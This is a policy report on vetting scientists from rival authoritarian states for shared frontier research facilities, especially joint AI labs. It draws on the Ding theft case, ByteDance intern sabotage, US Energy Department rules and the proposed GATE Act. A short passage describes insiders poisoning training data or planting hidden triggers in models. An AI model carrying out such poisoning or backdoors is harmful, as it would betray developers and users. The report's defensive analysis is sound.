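# Vetting staff from rival authoritarian states in shared frontier research facilities

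## What is at stake when rival states share a research staff

A shared frontier research facility is a laboratory that two or more states fund and run together, and whose work lies at the edge of what a technology can do. One example is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. Some members of such a project may be rival states, which compete with another member for the technology the laboratory is building. Scientists from a rival authoritarian state may be among the best in the field, but they may also answer, willingly or not, to a government whose intelligence services want that technology. Somebody has to decide whether they may work there, who checks them and what they may have access to. Vetting is any check on a person before or during their access to a site, information or technology.

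American officials and scientists have argued over versions of this problem since the 1940s, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) recounts. In the early 1980s, the worry was that Soviet weapons designers depended on American science. Today the worry is mostly about China and increasingly about artificial intelligence.

### What a joint AI facility would hold

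The most obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. The files can run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for a person with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though thefts may have gone undetected or undisclosed.

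Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, points out that such methods sit in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and that some of the most valuable could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights at once but has only that one model. The methods would let him build later models if he has the chips, data and engineers, as a state that is a serious competitor in AI probably does.

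The facility would also hold computing hardware, along with the designs and software that make thousands of chips work as one machine. Its test results would show what each model can do, including the dangerous things, and which attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded. An attacker could use a list of failed safeguards almost as a set of instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have staff sign confidentiality agreements covering both evaluation material and methods, even at the lowest of their five security levels.

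### Four kinds of loss

A facility can lose some of this when a staff member steals it, gives it up under pressure, sabotages the work, or learns a skill and lawfully takes it home. Vetting affects each of these very differently, though people tend to call them all "espionage".

Linwei Ding's case is the best-known example of deliberate theft in AI. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand confidential pages on Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, according to trial evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Over the same period, he was secretly negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic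 espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding's sentence was one day short of a year.

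The dates in Ding's case matter more for vetting than the verdict does. Ding had been at Google for three years before the thefts began, and he applied for a Shanghai government talent programme only in late 2023, after the copying. An investigator looking at him in 2019 would have found neither the thefts nor the application. A duty to declare outside jobs, or an alarm on large uploads, would have had a better chance of exposing him. Google's loss was also the same whether or not anyone in Beijing wanted the stolen pages, so a system that looks mainly for ties to a foreign government could miss equally damaging thefts.

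Staff who don't want to disclose anything can be pressured into it. For example, when a researcher flies home to see her parents, an airport officer might have her unlock her laptop "for security". A few days later, a polite visitor might ask what her colleagues are working on and mention her father's pension. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that states often get into travellers' devices under cover of airport inspections. Their catalogue of 44 routes of attack also includes extortion, and the experts they consulted worried about human intelligence work more than any other category.

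This researcher is honest, so she would pass a fair background check. An investigator can measure her exposure by finding out which relatives live within the government's reach and how often she travels to the country. These facts indicate how much leverage the government has over her, but they are almost no evidence of her character. Nearly everyone who grew up in her country has similar exposure, so an assessor who gives it much weight will in effect exclude people by nationality without saying so.

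Insiders can sabotage research without any foreign state's involvement. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, dismissed an intern, Keyu Tian, for altering code to disrupt colleagues' training runs. A court of first instance ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, and ByteDance has appealed. Tian says he stopped another intern's programs about five times in ten days because that intern had been stopping other people's, as the journalist 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. Former colleagues dispute this and describe four months of damage to two projects, according to the Chinese news report *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网, 2026).

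On either account, a quarrel at work seems to have set it off, which no file compiled before he arrived would have shown. He could do it because he was already inside. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses that insiders start with legitimate access. They can therefore poison training data or plant a hidden trigger in a model without breaking in. In a joint project, a member that has fallen behind might also want the shared model to fail, or to carry a flaw that only its own people know about. Controls on the work help more here than checks on the person. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to sign off on high-risk tasks, and the same rule would suit changes to a training run.

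The last kind of loss involves no wrongdoing. A young scientist might spend three years learning how to keep a very large training run from collapsing, copy nothing, and then take a job in her home city. Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) that the know-how to use a particular machine or run a particular experiment can take months or years to develop, and that a visitor to the laboratory can absorb it.

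Most such people have not gone home. Among Chinese citizens who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States, 88 per cent are still there after five years and 81 per cent after ten. But those figures are a poor guide to a joint facility, where many of the staff might be secondees, who are lent by a government that remains their employer and are meant to return. Vetting can do almost nothing about this, because their return is planned and there is nothing hidden to find. The members have to agree beforehand whether the knowledge secondees take home counts as a loss, and a state that helps pay for a laboratory will usually expect its scientists to come back knowing more than when they left.

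### What a check looks at

There are roughly three levels of background check, and the least thorough is a name search. In the United States, this is called an indices check, in which officials search intelligence and FBI records for the applicant's name. It helps identify people the agencies already know about. A clean result means only that the search found no record under that spelling of the name.

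A background investigation collects new information. American investigators search criminal records and financial history, and they may interview friends, acquaintances and family. Some applicants take a polygraph test. The investigation can take months, sometimes years, according to AI Frontiers. Investigators look for debts that would make a bribe tempting, conduct that someone could use for blackmail, and lies on the application form.

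A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. Officials base that decision on an investigation, so the clearance itself adds little knowledge about the applicant. It does mean that a government has officially endorsed the judgement, and monitoring normally continues afterwards. Continued monitoring matters a good deal, given how long Ding had worked at Google before he took anything.

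Several security researchers want AI companies to vet staff more strictly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that ordinary background and identity checks may not stop infiltrators backed by a capable state, and calls for something closer to clearances. One of its examples is Ding's conviction for stealing "for the benefit of China", but the judge threw out that part of the case a month later, so the example is now better evidence of theft than of state involvement. In the RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly think a laboratory would need vetting to government standards, plus limits on researchers' travel and communication, to hold off the leading state intelligence services. They doubt that companies could manage all of it without government help. Several governments could help a joint facility, but one of them runs the intelligence service that the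 others are worried about.

### Applicants from closed states

These checks work best on people who have lived where investigators can ask questions. If an applicant grew up in a closed state, the home government holds the school, court and police records, and outsiders see only what it chooses to hand over. Foreign investigators cannot go door to door in the applicant's home town, and even if they could, neighbours would be taking a risk by talking to them. The records are least reliable in the cases that matter most, because if an intelligence service has tasked the applicant (asked or ordered them to collect information or do harm), the same state can make the paperwork look fine.

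The investigator then has to decide what a gap in the applicant's record means. Refusing everyone with such a gap is a slow and expensive way to exclude a nationality, and approving them all is hardly a check.

By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, and AI Frontiers concludes that it might be impossible to complete checks on a large share of the people a secret American AI project would want. That is probably too pessimistic, because the count goes by where people took their first degree, and many of them have since spent years abroad, with landlords, banks and supervisors whom an investigator can reach. Investigators still can't check these researchers' childhood, family or university record, and they may be unable to check anything about a scientist who arrives straight from a state laboratory.

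### Trust in both directions

Excluding scientists from rival authoritarian states may be right for a purely national project, but it undercuts the reason for having a joint one. Placing its own scientists inside is one of the few ways a member state can check that the others are not building something for themselves. If a rival state joins and pays its share, but its scientists may not enter the rooms where the training happens, it has to take the other members' word. It may reasonably suspect them and keep its best people and chips for a programme at home.

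Members may not trust the project unless its staff is mixed, but a mixed staff may also lead them to distrust each other. When the facility admits scientists from rival authoritarian states, the other members wonder what those scientists send home, and they may start to hold back their own best methods. If every delegation keeps its good ideas to itself, the facility loses much of its value for research.

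Shared facilities face the same dilemma that the Congressional Research Service describes in open American science, where restrictions that protect security may also slow discovery, and slower discovery harms security too. More than half of the doctorate-level workforce in American computer science and mathematics is foreign-born. John Gannon, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, told the National Academies workshop that few reported cases at American universities had involved espionage, and cited a survey that found no more than ten incidents of insider espionage with China over twenty years. That figure covers only cases that came to light. Most university research is also intended for publication, so a facility holding unreleased model weights would attract more espionage effort.

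Most people who have thought about the problem take one of three positions. Some would exclude nationals of rival authoritarian states, at least from sensitive work, because they think no check can be good enough. Others would judge each applicant on what investigators can learn about that person, as US national laboratories have mostly done. A third group would accept a mixed staff, assume that some members will report to their home governments, and limit what any one person can access, as some proposals for joint AI projects do.

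Much of the disagreement is about facts. Judging applicants individually looks sensible if checks reliably identify those assigned to spy, but not if the checks mostly produce false alarms and miss spies. If an authoritarian government can pressure almost any of its citizens through their families, a scientist's honesty protects the facility less than one would hope. Limits on access help only if the valuable things stay behind the barrier, which is easier to arrange for a file of several terabytes than for an idea that can be explained over lunch. The other members also face a partly political question about how much talent, and how much of the rival's trust, they would give up for a lower risk of theft.

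## The case for excluding nationals of rival states

The fullest public case for exclusion comes from American officials and senators who want Chinese and Russian citizens out of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories, which work on everything from nuclear weapons to batteries and AI. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the department's science programmes in President Trump's first term, told senators in February 2025 that China had been successfully stealing from the laboratories for a generation (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). At the time, Chinese scientists could enter with the right official's approval. Dabbar said "the default should be no" and wanted a general ban with occasional waivers.

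Supporters of exclusion argue that a rival authoritarian state can force its citizens to hand over what they know. They also argue that background checks can't reveal who will face that pressure, and that there are too many applicants to check properly. They add that the rival doesn't let outsiders into its own laboratories on similar terms, so the host gives up more than it gets.

### Compulsion

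Senator Mike Lee, who chaired the hearing, said that Chinese law compels citizens to disclose anything that might serve the state's strategic goals. In June 2026, he and Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Energy Department that China's National Intelligence Law applies to citizens wherever they live. The Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) reproduces the letter. Senator Jim Risch accepted that a visiting student or engineer may have no bad intentions, but he said the Communist Party debriefs students when they go home and that everything they learned then belongs to the Party.

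This premise doesn't require most Chinese scientists to be spies. A government that can pressure any of its citizens can wait until some of them are in useful positions, then approach only those, long after the laboratory has checked them. Suppose that one in a hundred long-term Chinese researchers later gave in to such an approach. The June letter reports about 1,300 long-term assignments in a year, so that would mean roughly thirteen leaks, and the laboratory would struggle to identify the researchers responsible.

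The senators sometimes claim much more than this. In January 2026, eleven Republicans wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Beijing can compel scientists to turn over what they have learned (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). One paragraph later, they say that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), but nothing in the letter supports this stronger claim.

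People who accept the premise can still oppose a ban. Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, agreed at the hearing that the pressure on Chinese scientists is immense, but thought that "closing our doors" would help China as much as "closing our eyes", because the United States would lose foreign-born talent. She wanted clear standards of conduct for visiting researchers and a faster process for those who accept them.

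### What its holders think is wrong with vetting

The January letter gives three reasons why vetting isn't a sufficient safeguard. The department's counterintelligence office can't handle the number of Chinese applicants. China hides its scientists' links to the Party, so a search will probably miss them. Even a scientist with no such links can come under pressure later.

Some of these reasons support a ban better than others. The office could hire more people, and the letter doesn't give figures for the office's capacity or backlog. Concealed affiliations are a harder problem because the state that hides them also controls the records. The third reason is the strongest because it would hold even if the office had unlimited staff and perfect records.

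Dabbar's examples were mainly about poor administration. He said that the power to approve visitors had gradually passed from his old office to the individual laboratories, and that a Chinese employee could recommend a visiting Chinese group. He also described a Chinese national who used a job at one national laboratory to get into an important quantum project at another government institute. Cotton added that a scientist rejected by one laboratory can apply to the next. A shared list of refusals and a single senior official with the final say would fix much of this without excluding anyone by nationality. Dabbar himself recommended such an official, alongside the ban.

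His evidence of harm is more troubling. He said that as under secretary he found many people at the laboratories who were working for China, including on joint nuclear weapons work. According to a private intelligence report cited by MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, 162 Chinese scientists returned to universities and institutes in China between 1987 and 2021 after working at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Lee said former laboratory researchers are now helping China with hypersonic missiles, warheads and submarines.

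A background check would have found little against most of those 162 people, because taking a university job at home is not theft. A ban would have kept them from learning the skills in the first place, which is probably its biggest advantage over vetting. But a ban also keeps out everyone who would have stayed. Risch told the hearing that Chinese scientists can't settle in America because Beijing punishes their families, but Geraldine Richmond, Dabbar's successor under President Biden, pointed out that most Chinese citizens who earn doctorates in America are still there ten years later.

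### How many people have access

The two sides cite numbers that count different things. The most common figure comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported that the laboratories gave access to about 40,000 foreign citizens in the fiscal year ending September 2023, more than 8,000 of them Chinese or Russian. Cotton described this as one in five of the foreign scientists in the laboratories. But *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia from Accessing* (Ambrose, 2024) points out that many of those people were presumably visiting user facilities, which are large shared instruments, such as X-ray sources, that the department has long opened to outside researchers.

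| Fiscal year | What the figure counts | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese and Russian citizens with access to sites, information or technology | more than 8,000 | Ambrose |
| 2024 | Chinese nationals approved for access, leaving out permanent residents | about 3,200 | Office of Senator Tom Cotton |
| 2025 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | about 1,900 | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
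| 2025 | Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | about 1,300 | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| 2025 | Chinese nationals in formal employment | about 2,100 | Office of Senator Mike Lee |
| 2025 | Uses of user facilities by Chinese nationals, in person or remotely | more than 5,000 | Office of Senator Mike Lee |

The four figures for 2025 add up to more than 10,000, but the employment figure counts people while the last one counts uses. A physicist on a one-year assignment who ran twenty experiments at an X-ray source could add one to the assignments and twenty to the uses. Someone in Shanghai who logged in to the same instrument once would add one use without entering the building.

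The fall from 8,000 to 3,200 doesn't establish a trend either, because the first figure includes Russians and the second leaves out permanent residents. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) also doesn't make clear whether its figures are trips or people. It reports nearly 30,000 "trips" by Chinese, Iranian and Russian citizens, then breaks that total down as 28,028 Chinese nationals, 304 Iranians and 1,608 Russians. If these were trips, the number of people could be far smaller.

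The figures show that the department would find it hard to interview every Chinese applicant at length, but not how many of these people handled sensitive material or how many passed it on. In their June letter, Lee and Cotton were still asking the department how many Chinese nationals, if any, had access to export-controlled technology.

### Reciprocity

Cotton asked the witnesses how many American scientists work at comparable sites in China and Russia, and Dabbar thought there might be none. "There is zero reciprocity on this issue," Cotton said. Puglisi didn't have a number but agreed about the imbalance, and said China was also restricting foreign access to its data and academic papers. When Risch said he had never met anyone who had been inside a Chinese laboratory, Richmond replied that she had visited several in 2010. So "zero" is an exaggeration, though nobody at the hearing disputed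 that access is very unequal.

Unequal access could justify exclusion in two ways. The host might exclude the rival's nationals as a bargaining move and readmit them when the rival opens its own facilities. Or it might conclude that it gets little in return for the knowledge it shares, and exclude them regardless of what the rival does next. Dabbar seems to hold the second view, since he wants the ban to be a lasting default.

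This premise is the weakest of the four for a jointly run facility. The members would write equal access into the founding agreement, and the rival would pay its share and send some of its best people. Other members could still object if the rival kept a secret programme at home while its staff learned from everyone in the shared building. But inspections would address the secret programme more directly than a staffing ban would.

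### The GATE Act

In March 2025, Cotton, Lee and four other Republican senators introduced a bill based on this argument. The U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all seventeen laboratories. It covers short visits as well as stays of more than thirty days. It also covers access to information or technology, so it would seem to apply to remote users too. People who already have approval would lose it. Congress had already passed a narrower ban for the nuclear weapons laboratories.

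The bill exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents. The exemption is humane and practical, but hard to reconcile with the case for the bill. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence remains subject to Chinese law and often has parents in China. The January letter mentions the "hundreds, perhaps thousands" of such people in the laboratories as a further worry. A supporter could answer that permanent residents have usually lived in the United States for years, so investigators have more evidence to examine and the residents have more to lose. That is sensible, but it relies on evidence about a person's life, which is what individual vetting examines.

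The energy secretary could grant a waiver after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI counterintelligence official. He would have to certify that the benefits to the United States of admitting the person outweigh the national security and economic risks, and to send six congressional committees his specific reasons within thirty days.

Senator Angus King asked Dabbar whether a total ban would deprive the country of useful breakthroughs, and Dabbar pointed to the waivers. But officials may be reluctant to sign waivers, because they take personal responsibility for anything that goes wrong and nobody is blamed for a discovery that never happened. The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's work with China but allows exceptions, offers some precedent for this worry. According to Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, one analysis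 found that the paperwork strongly discourages NASA's leaders from proposing joint projects, however useful.

Rejected scientists may also go to work for the rival state. Senator Bill Cassidy recalled a Chinese scientist who lost his access to American work over a security issue, returned to China, and helped to start its missile programme. Cassidy seems to have meant Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who left California in 1955.

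The idea once had support from both parties. In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a similar ban, but the provision didn't make it into the defence bill. The Energy Department said it would significantly affect the laboratories. The Biden White House objected even to the narrower ban, because it would hinder talks with Chinese and Russian experts about stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

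The GATE Act has made little progress. Lee's office said in June 2026 that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it. Congressman Pat Harrigan introduced a House version in August with the same exemptions and waiver test (Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories*, 2026). That bill went to the House science committee with no other sponsor (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026) and was still there in early December. Both versions will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. A House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would instead withhold intelligence money from laboratories that don't restrict access for nationals of listed countries, ExecutiveGov reports.

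American funding agencies also moved to restrict research ties with China in 2026, though mostly by institution or country rather than by a scientist's nationality. In July the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a planned ban on funding work with Chinese institutions on US restricted lists, or with their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). It planned to apply the ban from 1 October, according to the University of Rochester. Pentagon audits of major universities ended more than 80 collaborations, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The White House budget office went furthest, proposing a rule in May that would bar federal grants for collaborations with a wide range of countries unless a law or a political appointee allowed an exception. Critics told Zhang's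 publication that a single Chinese participant could force American grant-holders out of a large consortium, although money that Congress gives directly to ITER would be safe. In September Congress blocked the rule until 11 December, and the National Science Foundation has since dropped draft provisions that rested solely on it, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, an American biologists' association. Congress still has to decide whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

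### From the national laboratories to frontier AI

The January letter was already about AI. It aimed to protect the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build an AI and supercomputing platform for research at the national laboratories. It called for a policy barring Chinese nationals from all laboratory sites, information and technology, and mentioned no waivers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that AI far more capable than people will decide the balance of power between states, and thinks American companies protect their secrets too weakly to keep them from China. He therefore wants government-grade vetting, security clearances and constant monitoring for the researchers who build it. The clearance requirement would exclude most foreign nationals without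 a separate rule on nationality, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises the government on AI security, is more explicit about nationality. It treats Chinese nationals at leading AI companies as a security risk because Beijing can put pressure on them.

Frontier AI strengthens the case for exclusion in one respect. One person who copies a set of model weights has taken the whole model, whereas a visitor who misuses an X-ray source may learn the results of only a few experiments. If a single mistaken approval could do that much damage, even a small chance of error per applicant may be more than a facility can accept. The drawbacks of exclusion are also greater in AI, because so many of the best researchers come from China.

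Aschenbrenner proposes that democracies build the technology together, then offer other countries, including authoritarian ones, a share of its peaceful benefits. A rival state could then gain without sending anyone into the laboratory, but it would have to take the builders' word that they were keeping their promises.

### Hackers and disloyal citizens

A ban on foreign nationals does not stop a hacker in another country, and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto asked the witnesses why nobody was talking about cyber threats. Puglisi said that cyber security belonged in a single comprehensive programme. Dabbar gave another example about personnel: his department had been paying for security software for the electric grid at a university where all the lead researchers were Chinese nationals. He took this as a reason for stricter rules from the top, which didn't really answer the question. Supporters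 of a ban could give a better reply. A hacker can steal files without learning the unwritten know-how that makes them useful, and an insider can help a hacker get in. Excluding likely insiders would therefore make hacking less rewarding and somewhat harder, though the facility would still need strong defences against outsiders.

Disloyal citizens are a harder problem for a rule based on nationality. Cassidy mentioned two people, apparently American citizens, who had recently been arrested for passing military information to China. Richmond said that some American scientists had gone to work in China because they needed the money, and that she had been offered $40,000 for an hour's work.

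Dabbar and Cotton accept that risk. Cotton said he did not mean people who had become citizens or even permanent residents, and Dabbar praised the four naturalised citizens who had run national laboratories in his time. They argue that a country has to trust its own citizens and can investigate them at home, but does not owe a rival's citizens the same trust. Each member of a joint facility could make the same argument about its own staff.

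## The case for judging each applicant, and how US national laboratories do it

At a February 2025 hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Geraldine Richmond and Anna Puglisi agreed with much of what the senators said about China. But neither wanted to shut the laboratories to scientists from China, and both thought that turning foreign scientists away would do real damage. Richmond said she had watched the threat grow over her fifty years in science, and Puglisi said that China uses students, scientists and business people to collect technology.

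Richmond said that because most Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates stay, the question was which of them to worry about. Individual vetting is mostly paperwork unless officials can answer that. If they can, they can refuse a few people and keep the rest, and a ban loses talent for little gain.

Her own answer relied on disclosure. Researchers who want the department's money must declare their foreign connections, including visits and financial support, and she tells university scientists that anyone caught hiding something will be excluded. This gives honest people a clear rule and lets officials act on a false statement without proving espionage. But when Senator Bill Cassidy pressed her on how to tell a security risk from someone who might simply leave for a better job, she described collecting as much information as applicants "will give us". A scientist working for an intelligence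 service would not volunteer that connection.

Puglisi was more sceptical of the existing safeguards. She said they were built to catch intelligence officers, military uses and illegal acts, on the assumption that the other side followed the rules. Her proposals included a national centre to gather open-source information and supply it to research institutions. Reviewers could then check an applicant's answers against evidence from other sources, which would probably help more than lengthening the application form.

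The two also disagreed about open science. Richmond feared that restrictions would spread to research that scientists would publish anyway. Puglisi supports open science too, but said that published papers often leave out the expensive parts, such as data, practical know-how and failed attempts. Her point applies strongly to frontier AI, where a list of failed training methods could save a competitor much time and computing power.

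Puglisi added that a researcher may gain equipment, data or prestige from a collaboration that does not benefit the country paying for the laboratory. The scientist who invites a visitor is therefore a poor judge of whether the visit is worth the risk, so someone else should decide.

### The application

The national laboratories already judge applicants individually under Order 142.3C, which the Department of Energy issued on 31 March 2026. The order, set out in the department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), covers unclassified sites, information and technology, including anything a foreign scientist uses remotely. The department had revised or cancelled about 58 of its directives by mid-August, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), but Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* still lists Order 142.3C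 alongside the August changes.

The procedure begins with nationality, although it ends with a decision about one person. The department keeps a list of countries of risk, which includes China and Russia. Under the Order, people count as nationals of such a country if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for or represent an organisation based there. A Canadian citizen who was born in Shanghai and left at the age of two therefore goes through the same procedure as someone who left last week. Only US citizenship would exempt her. The Order's definition is broader than that of the GATE Act, which goes by citizenship, but it leads to a longer review instead of a refusal.

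The laboratory enters a request in the department's central database. The request has to specify the technology or information involved, the area of the site, the dates and the reason for the visit. It also names the government programme that the visit would advance.

Applicants from countries of risk then complete a questionnaire. They give their full education history, up to ten years of work history without gaps, and contact details for their current supervisor and any recent doctoral adviser. They list every published paper with its co-authors, every patent, and the journals they have reviewed for in the past ten years. They must also declare money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, any service in its military, intelligence or security forces, and any immediate relatives who work for it. Researchers from most other countries need only supply a CV and a few identity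 details.

The publication questions are useful because the home government doesn't control the answers. A reviewer can look up a chemist's papers and see that five of her co-authors work at a military university. Military service is harder to check because the records are in the applicant's home country. The family question is narrow, so a researcher whose retired parents live in Wuhan can truthfully answer no even though the local police could pressure them.

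The next step is the indices check, which anyone from a country of risk normally needs before the first day of access. The department recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. If a laboratory needs to grant access sooner, it can ask for a consultation with counterintelligence officers instead, but only in exceptional circumstances and never for employment.

Approval lasts at most two years for people from countries of risk and four years for most others. After that, the laboratory has to make a new request. Scientists must report a change of employment within 30 days. If officials learn something important about a scientist, they have 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access.

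Renewal is only a limited answer to the objection that a government can wait until its citizens are in useful positions before approaching them. The second search covers the same sort of files as the first, and those files are unlikely to record a quiet threat to someone's father.

### The Risk Matrix

Some research is sensitive even though it is neither classified nor export-controlled. The department lists such work in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which sets the level of control for each topic. Richmond told the senators that the laboratories see especially high risks in AI, high-performance computing, quantum technology, biotechnology, and accelerator and battery science.

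If someone from a country of risk wants to work in an area that the matrix marks as restricted, the request normally goes to enhanced review. The head of the department's local office, which oversees the laboratory, first decides whether to pursue the request. If it goes ahead, the laboratory explains in writing how the access would benefit the United States. The department's counterintelligence office then uses the questionnaire to carry out a fuller background check with other intelligence agencies. Two headquarters officials review the request before it reaches an Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior officials, who makes the final decision or appoints someone to make it.

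For restricted fields, the Order already comes close to what Paul Dabbar wanted at the hearing, since it refuses requests unless a senior official finds a benefit to the country. But Dabbar also wanted Under Secretaries to approve all hiring and visits from countries of risk, with no power to delegate, which the Order doesn't require.

The Department of Energy makes two allowances for international projects. An Under Secretary can approve a category of restricted requests at once, for example those made under an agreement between governments. Scientists from the member countries of certain joint projects, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, do not need individual approval to receive information that the project generates and the members have agreed to share. They still need approval to enter a laboratory.

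A joint facility could use the same approach. Its members would first agree on what everyone may see, then vet people only for access to the rest. This agreement is easier to reach for neutrino measurements than for AI, because physicists expect to publish their measurements, while the members of an AI project might refuse to let everyone see model weights or training methods.

### Hosts, supervisors and approvers

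Every visiting scientist has a host, a laboratory employee who is responsible for the visit and reports suspicious activity. Hosts must be able to follow the visitor's work and may not take on more visitors than they can reasonably supervise. Someone from a country of risk may not host anyone from a country on the department's sensitive list.

The requirement for technical knowledge is one of the better parts of the Order, because it takes another scientist to notice that a visitor is downloading data her experiment doesn't need. But hosts may be reluctant to suspect people they like and whose work they depend on. Senator Jim Justice said that before he became governor of West Virginia, he completely trusted a Chinese national, then was "astounded" to learn of the man's ties to China. He gave no details, so the story is weak evidence about spying, but it does illustrate the risk of judging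 people by acquaintance.

People from the department's listed countries also may not directly supervise a contractor employee who holds a security clearance unless a senior official grants a two-year waiver. The official first considers a risk assessment from the counterintelligence office.

Only US citizens may approve access or use the central database. Under these rules, the Chinese employee in Dabbar's example could not approve or host the visiting Chinese group, but could apparently still recommend it.

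The citizenship rule makes sense in a laboratory that belongs to one country, but in a shared facility it would give one member a veto over everyone else's staff. The other members would surely want their own approvers.

### One scientist, three requests

Suppose a Chinese citizen living in the United States on a temporary visa works on AI for designing new materials. She first applies for four days at the X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, under an ordinary user agreement. The Order exempts such requests from the Risk Matrix review, even if the subject is restricted. She still fills in the questionnaire and needs an indices check before she arrives. A counterintelligence officer advises on the request, and a US citizen at the laboratory can then approve it.

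She next applies for an 18-month assignment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, in an area of AI that the matrix restricts. This time the outcome depends on the enhanced review. The head of the local office may decide the project isn't worth the trouble and not pursue the request, and then nobody at headquarters looks at her record. If the request goes forward, the Under Secretary or a delegate decides.

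Finally, she asks to spend a month in a non-public part of Los Alamos. The ban on nationals of covered foreign nations (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) applies before any ordinary review begins. She can enter only if a waiver is granted by the Energy Secretary or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the department's weapons laboratories.

Her character and history are the same in all three cases, but how hard it is for her to get in depends largely on where she would work and on what subject. The department relies heavily on limiting access and adds a check on each person. The exemption for user facilities is the oddest part, because she could study a restricted subject at Argonne for four days with much less scrutiny than at Oak Ridge. The exemption probably exists because user facilities mostly serve research meant for publication, but it depends on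 the agreement she signs and not on what she learns.

### The weapons-laboratory ban

Congress wrote the ban into the defence act for fiscal 2025, and it took effect on 15 April 2025. In December 2025, the fiscal 2026 act replaced the provision and moved it to another part of federal law. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*. Order 142.3C came out three months later but still cites the 2025 act. It calls the ban an "absolute prohibition", meaning that no official can approve an exception through the ordinary procedure. Both texts allow waivers but differ in other ways.

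| | Order 142.3C | Current statute |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ban applies | Any facility of the three weapons laboratories, except public areas | Non-public areas that directly support the nuclear security agency's mission |
| What officials must certify for a waiver | Admission is in the national security interest | The same, plus three further conditions |
| Notice to Congress | No period given | At least 30 days before admission |
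| Permanent residents | No exemption in the ban | Officials may admit them without a waiver |

Both texts also cover nuclear weapons plants and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion. The statute also requires that the visitor see no classified or restricted data, that the department first consult other agencies about reducing the risks, and that a background review find no previously unreported link to a covered nation's military or intelligence services.

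The last condition is weaker than it looks. The statute defines a "background review" as an indices check, which searches information the government already has. A scientist who declared past service in the Chinese military would meet the condition, because the link would no longer be unreported, though officials could still refuse them on other grounds. A scientist who hid the same service would fail the condition only if American agencies already knew about it.

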